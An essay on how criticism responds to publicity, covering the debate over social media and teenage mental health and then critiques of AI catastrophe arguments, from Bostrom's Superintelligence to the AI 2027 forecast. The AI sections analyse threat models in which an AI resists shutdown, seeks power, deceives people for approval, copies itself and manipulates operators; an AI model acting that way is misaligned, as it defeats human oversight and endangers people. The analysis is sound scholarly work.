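In one experiment, 40 students spent half an hour on each of four activities: walking on a treadmill, studying, using social media, and sitting in a quiet room with nothing to do. Their mood fell while they used social media, but it fell further while they sat in the quiet room. Ferguson compared these two conditions, which made the experiment the strongest evidence of a benefit in his collection. When Stein questioned this, one of the experiment's authors thanked him for describing the study accurately, but Ferguson said he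 was comfortable with his interpretation. His choice had some basis, because the authors had labeled the quiet room a control condition. But whether the experiment shows a benefit depends on whether social media use is compared with sitting idle or with walking.

Ferguson also made plainer errors. He counted those 40 students as 80, and counted 600 people in an experiment that supplied usable data for only 297. He gave an effect of zero to a study that had reported less depression and more life satisfaction. His own rules required studies of time spent on social media, but he included an experiment that took away pupils' phones for one school day and another that asked people to post more often on Facebook.

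Stein calculated that changing the treadmill study alone would raise the average to 0.106, with a range from 0.002 to 0.210. The result would become statistically significant, although the average would move by only about a tenth of a point on the questionnaire. He got an average of 0.146 after correcting the main errors.

All these corrections raise the estimate, and people who believe in a large effect are more likely to notice errors that lower it. But anyone can check the corrections, and Ferguson admitted that some of his sample sizes were wrong and promised to correct them. Jané, who was not an ally of Haidt's, agreed in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* (2024) that Ferguson's effect sizes had several flaws. He started his own meta-analysis, limited to depression and anxiety, which he planned to keep updating.

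The journal that had published Ferguson's paper then published a reanalysis by Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. They found that people did worse in experiments of less than a week and better in longer ones, with the greatest benefit at around three weeks. Jané had argued against publishing it because it relied on Ferguson's uncorrected data and on yet another cutoff for dividing the experiments.

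| Estimate | Experiments | Average d | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | All 27 | 0.088 | −0.018 to 0.197 |
| Rausch and Haidt, first version | 10 of two weeks or more | 0.20 | Not given |
| Jané | The same 10 | 0.177 | −0.005 to 0.360 |
| Rausch and Haidt, revised | The same 10 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Stein | 25, with corrections | 0.146 | 0.048 to 0.244 |
| Thrul and colleagues | Those of one week or more | 0.156 | Above zero |

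On the wellbeing questionnaire, these averages all fall between about 0.6 and 1.4 points. The parties disagreed much less about the effect's size than about whether to call it zero. Stein also got 0.26 from the 11 experiments that measured depression or anxiety, but he considered this very weak evidence because Ferguson had averaged those outcomes with others and wouldn't say which.

All these estimates reuse the same experiments, so their agreement isn't replication. A larger meta-analysis from 2025, which Haidt and Rausch cite, pooled 32 randomized trials with 5,544 participants. After excluding problematic cases, it found improvements of 0.19 in depression and 0.28 in anxiety. Another 2025 meta-analysis found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction, but most of its experiments lasted a week or less.

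Most participants in the experiments were young adults, although Haidt's thesis is mainly about puberty. They also knew whether they had given up social media, and many had presumably heard that it was bad for them. In 2020 Meta asked some users to leave Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to court documents, the company stopped the research and called the result "tainted" by the "existing media narrative." Meta had an obvious motive to dismiss the result, but its objection is reasonable. People who expect to feel better may report that they do, so publicity for a risk hypothesis can bias the experiments that test it.

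### What 120 researchers agreed on

In *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*, Capraro, Globig and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to judge 26 claims from *The Anxious Generation*. Publicity clearly prompted their work. They chose the book because it made many testable claims, and because governments were considering or adopting its proposals before anyone had surveyed expert opinion on them.

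They used the Delphi method. Experts give their views separately, organizers turn those views into draft statements, and the experts rate and criticize the drafts over several rounds. Haidt and Rausch helped word the claims but didn't analyze the experts' answers.

At least 92 percent of those who rated each final statement called it accurate or somewhat accurate. Many of the statements were about how weak the evidence was, so this agreement supports Haidt less than it might seem to. Nearly everyone agreed that teenagers' mental health had declined in the United States and that heavy use can cause some sleep problems. About 94 percent also agreed that the evidence could neither support nor challenge the claim that a minimum age of 16 would help. Yet in the first survey, most had thought an age limit would probably do some good.

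Haidt and Rausch later cited the panel as strongly agreeing that 25 of the 26 claims were "probably true." They were describing the first survey, taken before the experts had reviewed the evidence together, and in that survey a majority chose "probably true" for only 23 claims. None of the claims was that social media had caused the national rise in mental illness, so the panel never voted on the most disputed part of the thesis.

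Capraro and colleagues personally invited Ferguson, Orben, Przybylski and Candice Odgers, the psychologist whom Haidt and Rausch call their most vocal critic. None of the four is an author of the paper, though some may have answered anonymously. The psychologist Ruben Arslan wrote that at least two skeptics had stayed out or left because they didn't trust the process.

Arslan thought it was too early to seek a consensus. He noticed that in the first survey, some experts had reported field experiments on questions where the final summary cited none. The answers were anonymous, so he couldn't ask which experiments they meant. He worried that people who admitted uncertainty had dropped out, leaving those who overestimated the evidence. However, he checked only one claim by hand and used an AI model to check the rest. He also mocked the more than 70 answers that ticked both "no evidence" and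 some kind of evidence. That was a little unfair, because the "no evidence" option also covered theory and anecdotes, which can exist alongside a correlation.

The announcement made matters worse. According to Arslan, a senior author wrote a post, since deleted, that compared rejecting the consensus to denying climate change. A month after the paper's release, and before peer review, the think tank AEI recommended it to policymakers as better support for regulation than pressure from parents.

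The paper was later retitled *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*. The new abstract describes what "a large majority" believed and adds that the evidence for most other claims was insufficient. It doesn't explain why the word "consensus" was dropped, but the new title avoids the complaint that a panel without the best-known skeptics couldn't claim a consensus.

### Accusations and slogans

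Some of Jané's critics were less polite than Rausch and Haidt. In emails and comments, they accused him of working for drug companies, social media companies or the government. He replied that he was a graduate student who lived with his parents to save on rent.

Jané's supporters misused his work too. On X, users attached a note to Haidt's post, citing Jané as having shown that reducing social media use has no effect. Jané hadn't said that, and he didn't mind when the note disappeared. A more accurate note about the missing ranges replaced it, but that disappeared too, apparently because Haidt's followers voted it down. Someone who saw only the posts on X could easily have missed the valid criticism.

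Professional writing wasn't always calmer. Replication Index's *World Happiness, Anglo Youth Decline, & Social Media* compares reading Haidt's latest chapter to listening to 24 hours of Fox News. The title of a meta-analysis of 46 studies by Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues reports "No Evidence" of a correlation between social media use and teenagers' mental health problems, and Haidt and Rausch used "harming adolescents" in a title of their own.

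Other criticism was more useful. Sewall and Parry (2024) objected in *Social media and youth mental health* that single-cause explanations ignore upbringing, environment and other influences, and urged researchers to state their theories more precisely.

Official attention hasn't ensured that everyone considers the same evidence either. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three high-profile reports on social media and adolescents and found that less than 1 percent of their sources overlapped.

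### The evidence in 2026

Haidt and Rausch's chapter in the 2026 World Happiness Report separates the two claims more clearly than before. It distinguishes the product safety question (whether social media is safe for teenagers) from the historical trends question (what caused the rise in mental illness). Haidt and Rausch compare themselves to prosecutors and ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, whether the harm is more likely than not.

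This distinction removes a source of confusion, but the chapter also gives critics more to refute. The book's main argument about mental health concerned anxiety and depression. The safety question also covers cyberbullying, sexual extortion and contact with predators, which nobody doubts happen online. A critic who disproved the argument about depression would still not have shown that social media is safe.

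Haidt and Rausch also argue that a small average effect can matter a great deal. Suppose scores on the wellbeing questionnaire average 51, with a standard deviation of 7, and a score below 41 indicates probable depression. About 7.7 percent of people score that low. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, or 1.5 points, the share below 41 would fall by a third, to about 5 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the least happy people gain as much as everyone else. If only people who scored above 45 benefited, the number below 41 wouldn't change.

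The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, estimated an effect of only 0.09 standard deviations, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*. That is nearly identical to Ferguson's average, but the institute concluded that the harm could be substantial because so many young people use social media.

The best support for the historical claim comes from studies of places that happened to get Facebook or fast internet at different times. Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and researchers found that symptoms of mental illness increased soon after it arrived on a campus. Studies of the spread of fast internet in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States also found worsening mental health, especially among young women, though people use fast internet for many things besides social media.

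Comparisons between countries are less favorable to the hypothesis. In the *Executive summary* of the same report, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) note that outside North America and Western Europe, young people's happiness hasn't fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. According to Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), heavier use in the United States seems to explain only a small difference from Britain.

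The strongest recent evidence against the individual claim comes from University of Manchester researchers, who surveyed about 25,600 British pupils once a year from 2021 to 2023, when the pupils were roughly 12 to 15. They compared each pupil with that pupil's own usual level, so that lasting differences between anxious and cheerful children would not be mistaken for effects of a change in use. Pupils who used social media more than usual did not report more emotional difficulties than usual the next year.

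A yearly survey can miss harms that last a few months, and this one relied on pupils' own estimates of their time online. The method also treats any lasting harm from before the study as part of a pupil's usual level. Haidt and Rausch mention the result only in an endnote, explaining that it appeared during final editing and that they have asked for the data.

The Manchester researchers then went beyond their evidence. Two of them wrote in The Conversation, Platformer reports, that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. But the team had studied pupils who changed their own habits while their friends stayed online. They hadn't tested what happens when everyone leaves together, which Haidt's case for a ban largely depends on. Platformer concluded that the two sides were "talking past each other."

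### Laws before tests

Australia's parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, eight months after Haidt's book proposed the same limit. The expert panel, the larger meta-analysis and the Manchester study had not yet appeared. Legislators could have read five years of skeptical research on whether social media causes depression, but much less on whether an age limit would prevent depression. The law took effect in December 2025.

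Haidt and Rausch defend acting early. They say that delaying action will harm millions if they are right, while if they are wrong, teenagers will mainly have waited a few years to open accounts. Some experts on the panel thought a ban could do more harm than that, because gay or disabled teenagers may depend on social media for support they can't find nearby. In 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming young users' mental health.

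Removing phones from schools is easier to study. According to Platformer, several studies found that it improved academic performance, particularly among weaker students. The panel judged the evidence on mental health too limited and inconsistent to support a conclusion. The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026), which also reviewed milder measures, found encouraging short-term results from prompting people to reflect on their use and from making habitual scrolling slightly harder, but few of the studies followed people for long.

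Criticism therefore came too late to test the policy before Australia adopted it, but it could still affect whether Australia keeps the law and whether other countries copy it. Waiting for better experiments on individuals would not have settled the matter, because they can't show what happens when a whole age group leaves social media. Researchers can learn this from the law if they measure teenagers' mental health in the same way before and after it, both in Australia and in similar countries without a ban.

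## Criticism of the case for AI catastrophe since 2014

Critics of the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction cannot test it with a trial, or with a before-and-after comparison like the one researchers can make of Australian teenagers under an age limit. They have had to examine the argument step by step, as critics of nuclear winter did. Critics of nuclear winter could at least burn a forest and measure the smoke, but the machines that worried the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom did not exist when he made the best-known case for AI catastrophe in *Superintelligence* (2014).

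### Bostrom's argument

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Bostrom's argument that it could destroy humanity has roughly five steps:

1. Capability may grow fast. An AI that can improve its own design also gets better at improving it, so it could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had time to react.
2. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Skill at achieving goals can go with almost any goal, including a worthless one. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
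3. Good goals are hard to specify. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat. In the usual modern example, a factory owner asks a superintelligence for as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the world's resources into paperclips.
4. Most goals give reasons to seek power. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it will do more of it if it keeps running, gains resources and stops people from changing its goals. The name for this is instrumental convergence.
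5. People couldn't correct the mistake. A superintelligence would foresee attempts to switch it off and plan around them.

The probabilities of these steps multiply, so people who differ moderately about each one can differ enormously about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the danger at about 3 percent. The result would be 33 percent with an 80 percent chance for each step, and 0.03 percent with a 20 percent chance. Real estimates are even further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers it practically zero.

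### The first replies

Bostrom's book and warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking soon had "the media buzzing," according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014). In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who disliked this coverage, asked fellows of a leading AI society when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 thought it would never happen.

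Etzioni published the results under a headline saying that experts didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat. But he had asked them when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. One of the 54 was Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook and was worried about superintelligent AI. Russell and Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review) that Etzioni hadn't addressed the reason for the book's impact.

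Others thought the problem had an obvious solution. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, who asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one." The five questions for judging criticism give these results:

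| Question | Etzioni's survey | Schmidt's off switch | Pinker's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address the claim made? | Only the timing | Partly, but it skips the reasons an AI would resist | Partly, but Bostrom feared an accident |
| Does it bring data or a found error? | Data | Neither | Neither |
| Could it have come out the other way? | Yes | Not a test | Not a test |
| Was there uptake? | A rebuttal, but no apparent change | None apparent | None apparent |
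| Did publicity cause it? | Yes, Etzioni was answering news coverage | Probably, since he was answering a popular fear | Probably |

None of the three examined whether a machine could improve itself rapidly, or whether its goals would really lead it to seek power.

### A sympathizer finds few critics

In 2018 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Oxford institute Bostrom directed, spoke at a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. Many of them had changed careers because of AI or were considering it. About 5 percent of the grants from the movement's leading funder, worth millions of dollars, went to work on AI risk.

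Garfinkel (2018) said in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* that the published case that an AI accident could end civilization consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that there was "very little substantive written criticism" of it. Many AI researchers had dismissed the argument, often after seeing only a summary, but hardly any had written a point-by-point rebuttal. Garfinkel thought that skeptical experts generally wouldn't take the time to write one, and that other people might be afraid of sounding ignorant.

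Garfinkel's own objections were much more specific than the first replies. He saw no clear reason to expect one system to leap far ahead of every other system and every human in a short time, as happens in the classic scenarios. In those scenarios, the system also becomes generally capable before it receives its goal. Machine learning roughly reverses this order, because developers give feedback throughout training and so direct a system's behavior as it becomes more capable. Finally, the paperclip story assumes that a machine can't learn what people want because they can't state it precisely. But machines had learned to recognize faces and fly helicopters, even though nobody can state precisely how to do either.

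The objection to sudden leaps weakens the case for catastrophe most. If capability grows gradually, weaker systems will probably fail first and do less harm, and people can learn from those failures. The point about faces is less decisive because it shows that a machine can learn a standard nobody can write down, but not that the machine will adopt this standard as its goal. A system trained on human approval might learn to seek the approval itself, even if it has to deceive people to get it.

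Some defenders replied that people had taken the classic arguments too literally, but that the arguments still gave grounds for suspicion when combined with evidence about real systems. Garfinkel had already warned that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, this "justification drift" may be a sign of motivated reasoning. However, people also change their reasons when they accept a good criticism. A partial test is whether they become less confident after giving up a reason.

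In July 2020 the careers organization 80,000 Hours released a 158-minute interview in which Garfinkel went through the arguments. At least one listener then lowered their estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff this century, meaning one lasting less than six months. The listener had put the chance at about 50 percent right after reading Bostrom's book, had already lowered it to between 10 and 30 percent before the interview, and put it at between 5 and 20 percent afterward.

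Other parts of the exchange went less well. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel mentions that he recorded the interview about a year before its release. Soren, who presented at an online reading group on AI safety, responded to the interview with 80 minutes of video. He argued that several of the arguments Garfinkel had attacked weren't in Bostrom's book or in an earlier debate involving Yudkowsky. He also complained that a spoken interview lacked the precision and references needed to check it, though a video has much the same fault. The interviewer replied that he probably wouldn't have time to watch, and pointed to four written documents by Garfinkel, which Soren had seen and dismissed early on.

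### Four to six years of publicity

Publicity may have helped prompt Garfinkel's criticism. He said it was a good time to take stock because the movement's interest in AI was growing, and the book had contributed to that interest. But Garfinkel was a sympathizer at Bostrom's own institute, and his criticism came four to six years after the book was published. Most of the outsiders a bestseller might have attracted had not read the argument closely enough to criticize it.

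Critics of nuclear winter had been much quicker, but they had climate models to run. AI researchers who doubted that a machine would suddenly improve itself had nothing comparable, so in 2018 the lack of something to test was probably a bigger obstacle to criticism than a lack of publicity.

Publicity also seems to have spread Bostrom's conclusion much further than his reasons. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics. Sixty-three percent of respondents, and 70 percent of the academics, had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the fourth step of the argument, or had only heard of it. Some may have known the idea by another name, but it was evidently unfamiliar to many experts a decade after the book appeared.

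The least concerned people in Field's survey also knew the least about such concepts. This doesn't prove that learning the argument convinces people, since those who already find it plausible have more reason to study it. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship program that Field belonged to. People unfamiliar with the concepts were not always indifferent, since 77 percent of the whole sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

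### The wave of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and public warnings about AI soon followed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. The same month, leading scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

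Replies appeared within weeks, but mostly in newspapers, interviews and social media. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically developed the case against existential risk. They overstated this a little, because they cited only a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, who had also written papers such as "Against the singularity hypothesis." But they were right that the most popular objections had received little rigorous treatment, even from the people who made them. They set out three of these objections as premises and conclusions, then tried to refute them.

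The best known criticism was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future and leads politicians to legislate for it. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

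Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for the distraction argument. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and executives in other industries have dominated policy debates by playing risks down. In September 2024 California's governor signed bills against deepfakes (fake images and recordings made with AI) but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Still, a few examples can't show where attention went overall, and the researchers concede that there may be trade-offs. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, so they weren't neutral judges, although this doesn't affect whether the examples are accurate.

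According to the objection from human frailty, AI becomes dangerous only through familiar human failings, such as carelessness, greed and gullibility. On this view, we should therefore work on those failings, which we have other reasons to reduce, and needn't devote many resources to scenarios of machines taking over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. And if every bad outcome is attributed to human frailty, the objection applies to all technology and doesn't help us decide what to do about AI.

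Schmidt and Pinker had already made versions of the remaining objection, that people will have several chances to prevent a catastrophe. People could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of its electricity and computer chips, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could hack its way to weapons, copy itself elsewhere and manipulate its operators. This part of their reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A machine that exceeds us at everything will outwit us by definition, but critics doubt that such a machine could appear before weaker, more dependent ones. Hacking also wouldn't keep a chip factory running without its workers.

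Their reply about the period before superintelligence is stronger. To stop in time, developers would have to recognize a dangerous system and cooperate in not building it. New abilities have often surprised them, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed. (Some may have thought the systems of 2023 weren't dangerous enough to justify one.)

### How much doubt is enough

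In June 2023 *Nature*, probably the world's most influential scientific journal, published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. It dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit for an acceptable risk of extinction. *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger with that much confidence.

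Price's rule is a useful standard for deciding what to ignore. A critic who persuades us that the danger is 3 percent and not 33 percent has made a large correction but hasn't given us a reason to stop worrying. However, the rule can't be used to estimate the probability. People could also use it to dismiss criticism of any prediction that is terrible enough, since hardly any argument about the future can justify odds of 10 million to one. Price answers that we should apply the rule when people with relevant expertise raise the concern, and that their estimates for AI are far from tiny. That excludes cranks, but it relies heavily on expert estimates that range from practically zero to 99 percent.

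### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the Nature editorial's claim by experiment. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three studies. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. If reading about existential threats distracts people from present harms, the first group should have rated those harms as less serious than the control group did.

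In the first study, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and the ratings for present harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second study, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not appear again in the third and largest study.

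The experiments could have supported the critics, and Hoes wasn't looking for a result that favored the people warning of extinction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a post announcing the findings, in which Hoes called the concern about extinction "sci-fi doom."

But the distraction argument is largely about scarce resources, such as legislators' time, regulators' budgets and space on front pages. A committee has to divide its time between two dangers, even if survey respondents can rate both more highly at once. The experiments are therefore evidence only against the idea that headlines about extinction make readers care less about present harms. To test the rest of the argument, researchers would have to count things like bills, grants and staff.

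### Where the two sides disagree

Public disputes about AI can look like conflicts of values, with one side caring about future people and the other about present victims. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this impression using Lex Fridman Podcast interviews from 2018 to 2026. They had several language models break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a fact, forecast, definition, causal claim or value judgment. The models then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and searched for contradictory premises.

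Koçak and colleagues counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others. The results for the main types were:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Facts | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgments | 17% | 11% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulative ones, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling AI permanently would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, and that humanity would get no second chance.

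Guests on one podcast are not a random sample of experts. Speakers also left more than 40 percent of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which supports the extraction but not necessarily the comparison between speakers. A joint forecasting study by opposing experts had also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. If that is right, new evidence could still change the debate considerably, unless people start treating their forecasts as a matter of loyalty.

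### The academic objections

In his paper, Thorstad disputes the first step of Bostrom's argument. He argues that its defenders haven't justified the rapid growth they assume, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Suppose an AI repeatedly doubles its research speed, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the next two take 1.5 and 2.25 years, so progress slows. If each requires only 1.5 times as much, the next two take about 9 and 7 months, and the infinite series of doublings would in theory take four years in total.

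The fast version would run into physical limits, and nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth. Thorstad's objection is rigorous because it identifies a quantity that the argument depends on and its defenders had not established. Defenders can reply that past research by humans is a poor guide to research by millions of copies of an AI. They can also drop the claim of an intelligence explosion and argue that machines that overtake us slowly could still escape our control, but then they have to explain why we would fail to correct the machines along the way.

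Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2022 paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception to the lack of academic criticism. Müller and Cannon argue that the case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that surpassed us at everything would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals. But the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as only the skill of achieving whatever goals one has. A machine able to outwit us might therefore be able to see that making paperclips is pointless.

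There is a real ambiguity here, but it gives us little reason to feel safer. People who can reflect on their goals sometimes still pursue cruel ones. A machine might also surpass us at science, planning and persuasion without being good at moral reflection, and those abilities would be enough to make it dangerous.

### Objections that progress has overtaken

The objection that superintelligence is too distant to worry about depended on the limits of AI at the time. All of Etzioni's respondents were right that it wouldn't arrive within 10 years. But most of them predicted that it would take more than 25 years, which looks much less likely than it did in 2016 because AI systems now write large programs and prove difficult theorems. Ten of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues analyzed argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and this objection also weakens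 as AI improves.

Other objections don't depend on AI's current limits. Some optimists on the podcast argued that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. That could be true of a very capable machine. The ambiguity Müller and Cannon identified and LeCun's point about countermeasures could also apply to such a machine. Thorstad's objection depends on how quickly research becomes harder, which researchers can now try to measure in AI development.

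Progress in AI has also weakened part of the case for catastrophe. Language models routinely follow vague requests that nobody could turn into precise rules, as Garfinkel's examples of faces and helicopters suggested they might. It is now less plausible than in 2014 that a machine would cause a paperclip disaster by taking its instructions too literally, though a machine that understands its instructions may still have other goals.

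Garfinkel's doubts about a sudden leap have held up so far, since several companies have advanced through a series of models and none has left the others far behind. Schmidt, however, was warning by 2023 that AI could kill many people, mainly through malicious use. His change of mind doesn't refute what he said in 2016, but his off-switch argument was already weak then, because Bostrom had explained two years earlier why a superintelligence would try to stop anyone from using it.

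## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then, depending on what governments do, may kill everyone. The group also published a forecasting model and its code, which gave critics calculations to check, as Bostrom's argument had not. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which contains no such model and little about dates. Both works addressed the general public and soon drew long, detailed criticism. Critics of AI 2027 found errors that moved one of its central dates by more than two years, while the book's critics have not changed its thesis.

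### A forecast that anyone could run

The AI 2027 team didn't expect the whole story to come true. Co-author Eli Lifland explained on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned, and then had to fill in details that were individually unlikely. He gave the particular goals that the AIs have in the story a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. A critic who calls such a detail improbable is therefore making a point the team already accepts.

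The timing in AI 2027 was easier to criticize. Its model forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extends a trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. An AI has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

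The modelers started with a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that it would first double in about four and a half months. They also had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years of human work, while a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, chose a month and a half. In some simulations every doubling took equally long, which is exponential growth. In a similar share, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. A rough calculation, with 2,000 working hours in a year, shows how much this matters:

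| Growth of the time horizon | Time to reach 1.5 months | Time to reach 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

On the faster curve, the two forecasters' very different thresholds are only eight months apart. The curve also has a limit, because the doubling times add up to a finite number:

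4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months, the time horizon is infinite.

### A physicist reads the code

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal was at first content to dismiss the forecast and wait for it to fail. But it kept spreading, helped by a YouTube video with millions of views, so titotal decided to read the code. This is unusually direct evidence that publicity prompted rigorous criticism. The critique appeared in June, after Lifland checked it for factual errors, and was almost as long as the model's documentation.

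One objection was that the 45-month limit doesn't depend on where the curve starts. Even if AI could do only tasks that take a person a nanosecond, the curve would reach infinity on the same date. The authors later answered that a much weaker AI should also have a longer first doubling time, which would move the whole curve later. This is reasonable, but the original documentation gave little justification for this particular curve.

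The model also fitted the past badly. It assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, and it expressed the speedup as a multiplier, where 1 means no effect. When titotal ran the model backward, the multiplier for 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. The faster curve also missed METR's earlier measurements once the speedup was included. Titotal then fitted two other curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

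Titotal's complaint about missing uncertainty was probably the easiest to address. The modelers drew most quantities from a range of values, but they fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and assumed that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. At 10 percent, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. At 5 percent it would take 90 months, and at 20 percent it would take less than two years.

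Titotal also found that a graph the team had shared widely didn't come from the model. Lifland ran the simulations to check and agreed that the graph was unrepresentative. Titotal also wrongly accused the team of a falsehood for supposedly leaving a quantity out of its documentation. The quantity was in a table, and titotal corrected the post and apologized.

### What the authors changed

The authors had already offered rewards for finding errors, and they paid titotal $500. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traced the impossible multiplier for 2022 to a bug. The authors had set the multiplier at about 1.1 in the present and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. Halfway between, the code used the geometric mean of these numbers (3.06). Lifland had meant to average only the amounts by which they exceed 1 (0.1 and 7.5). The geometric mean of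 those amounts is 0.87, giving a multiplier of 1.87. The bug therefore made AI speed up research much too early in the model.

Fixing it would have made the model's median arrival date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. Another critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500. Using Lifland's estimates, all the corrections from both critics and a few of the authors' own moved the median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

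The authors first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move their overall median, but later edited this to say that it might. They also dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve because titotal had shown that it either failed or supported the opposite conclusion.

The AI 2027 forecasters still defended the faster-than-exponential curve itself, and decided they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that exponential growth never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect faster growth eventually, but it doesn't show that it has begun. Lifland also estimated how hard each successive doubling of the time horizon should be, before checking what this implied for the model. By those estimates, the curve rose too quickly at short time horizons.

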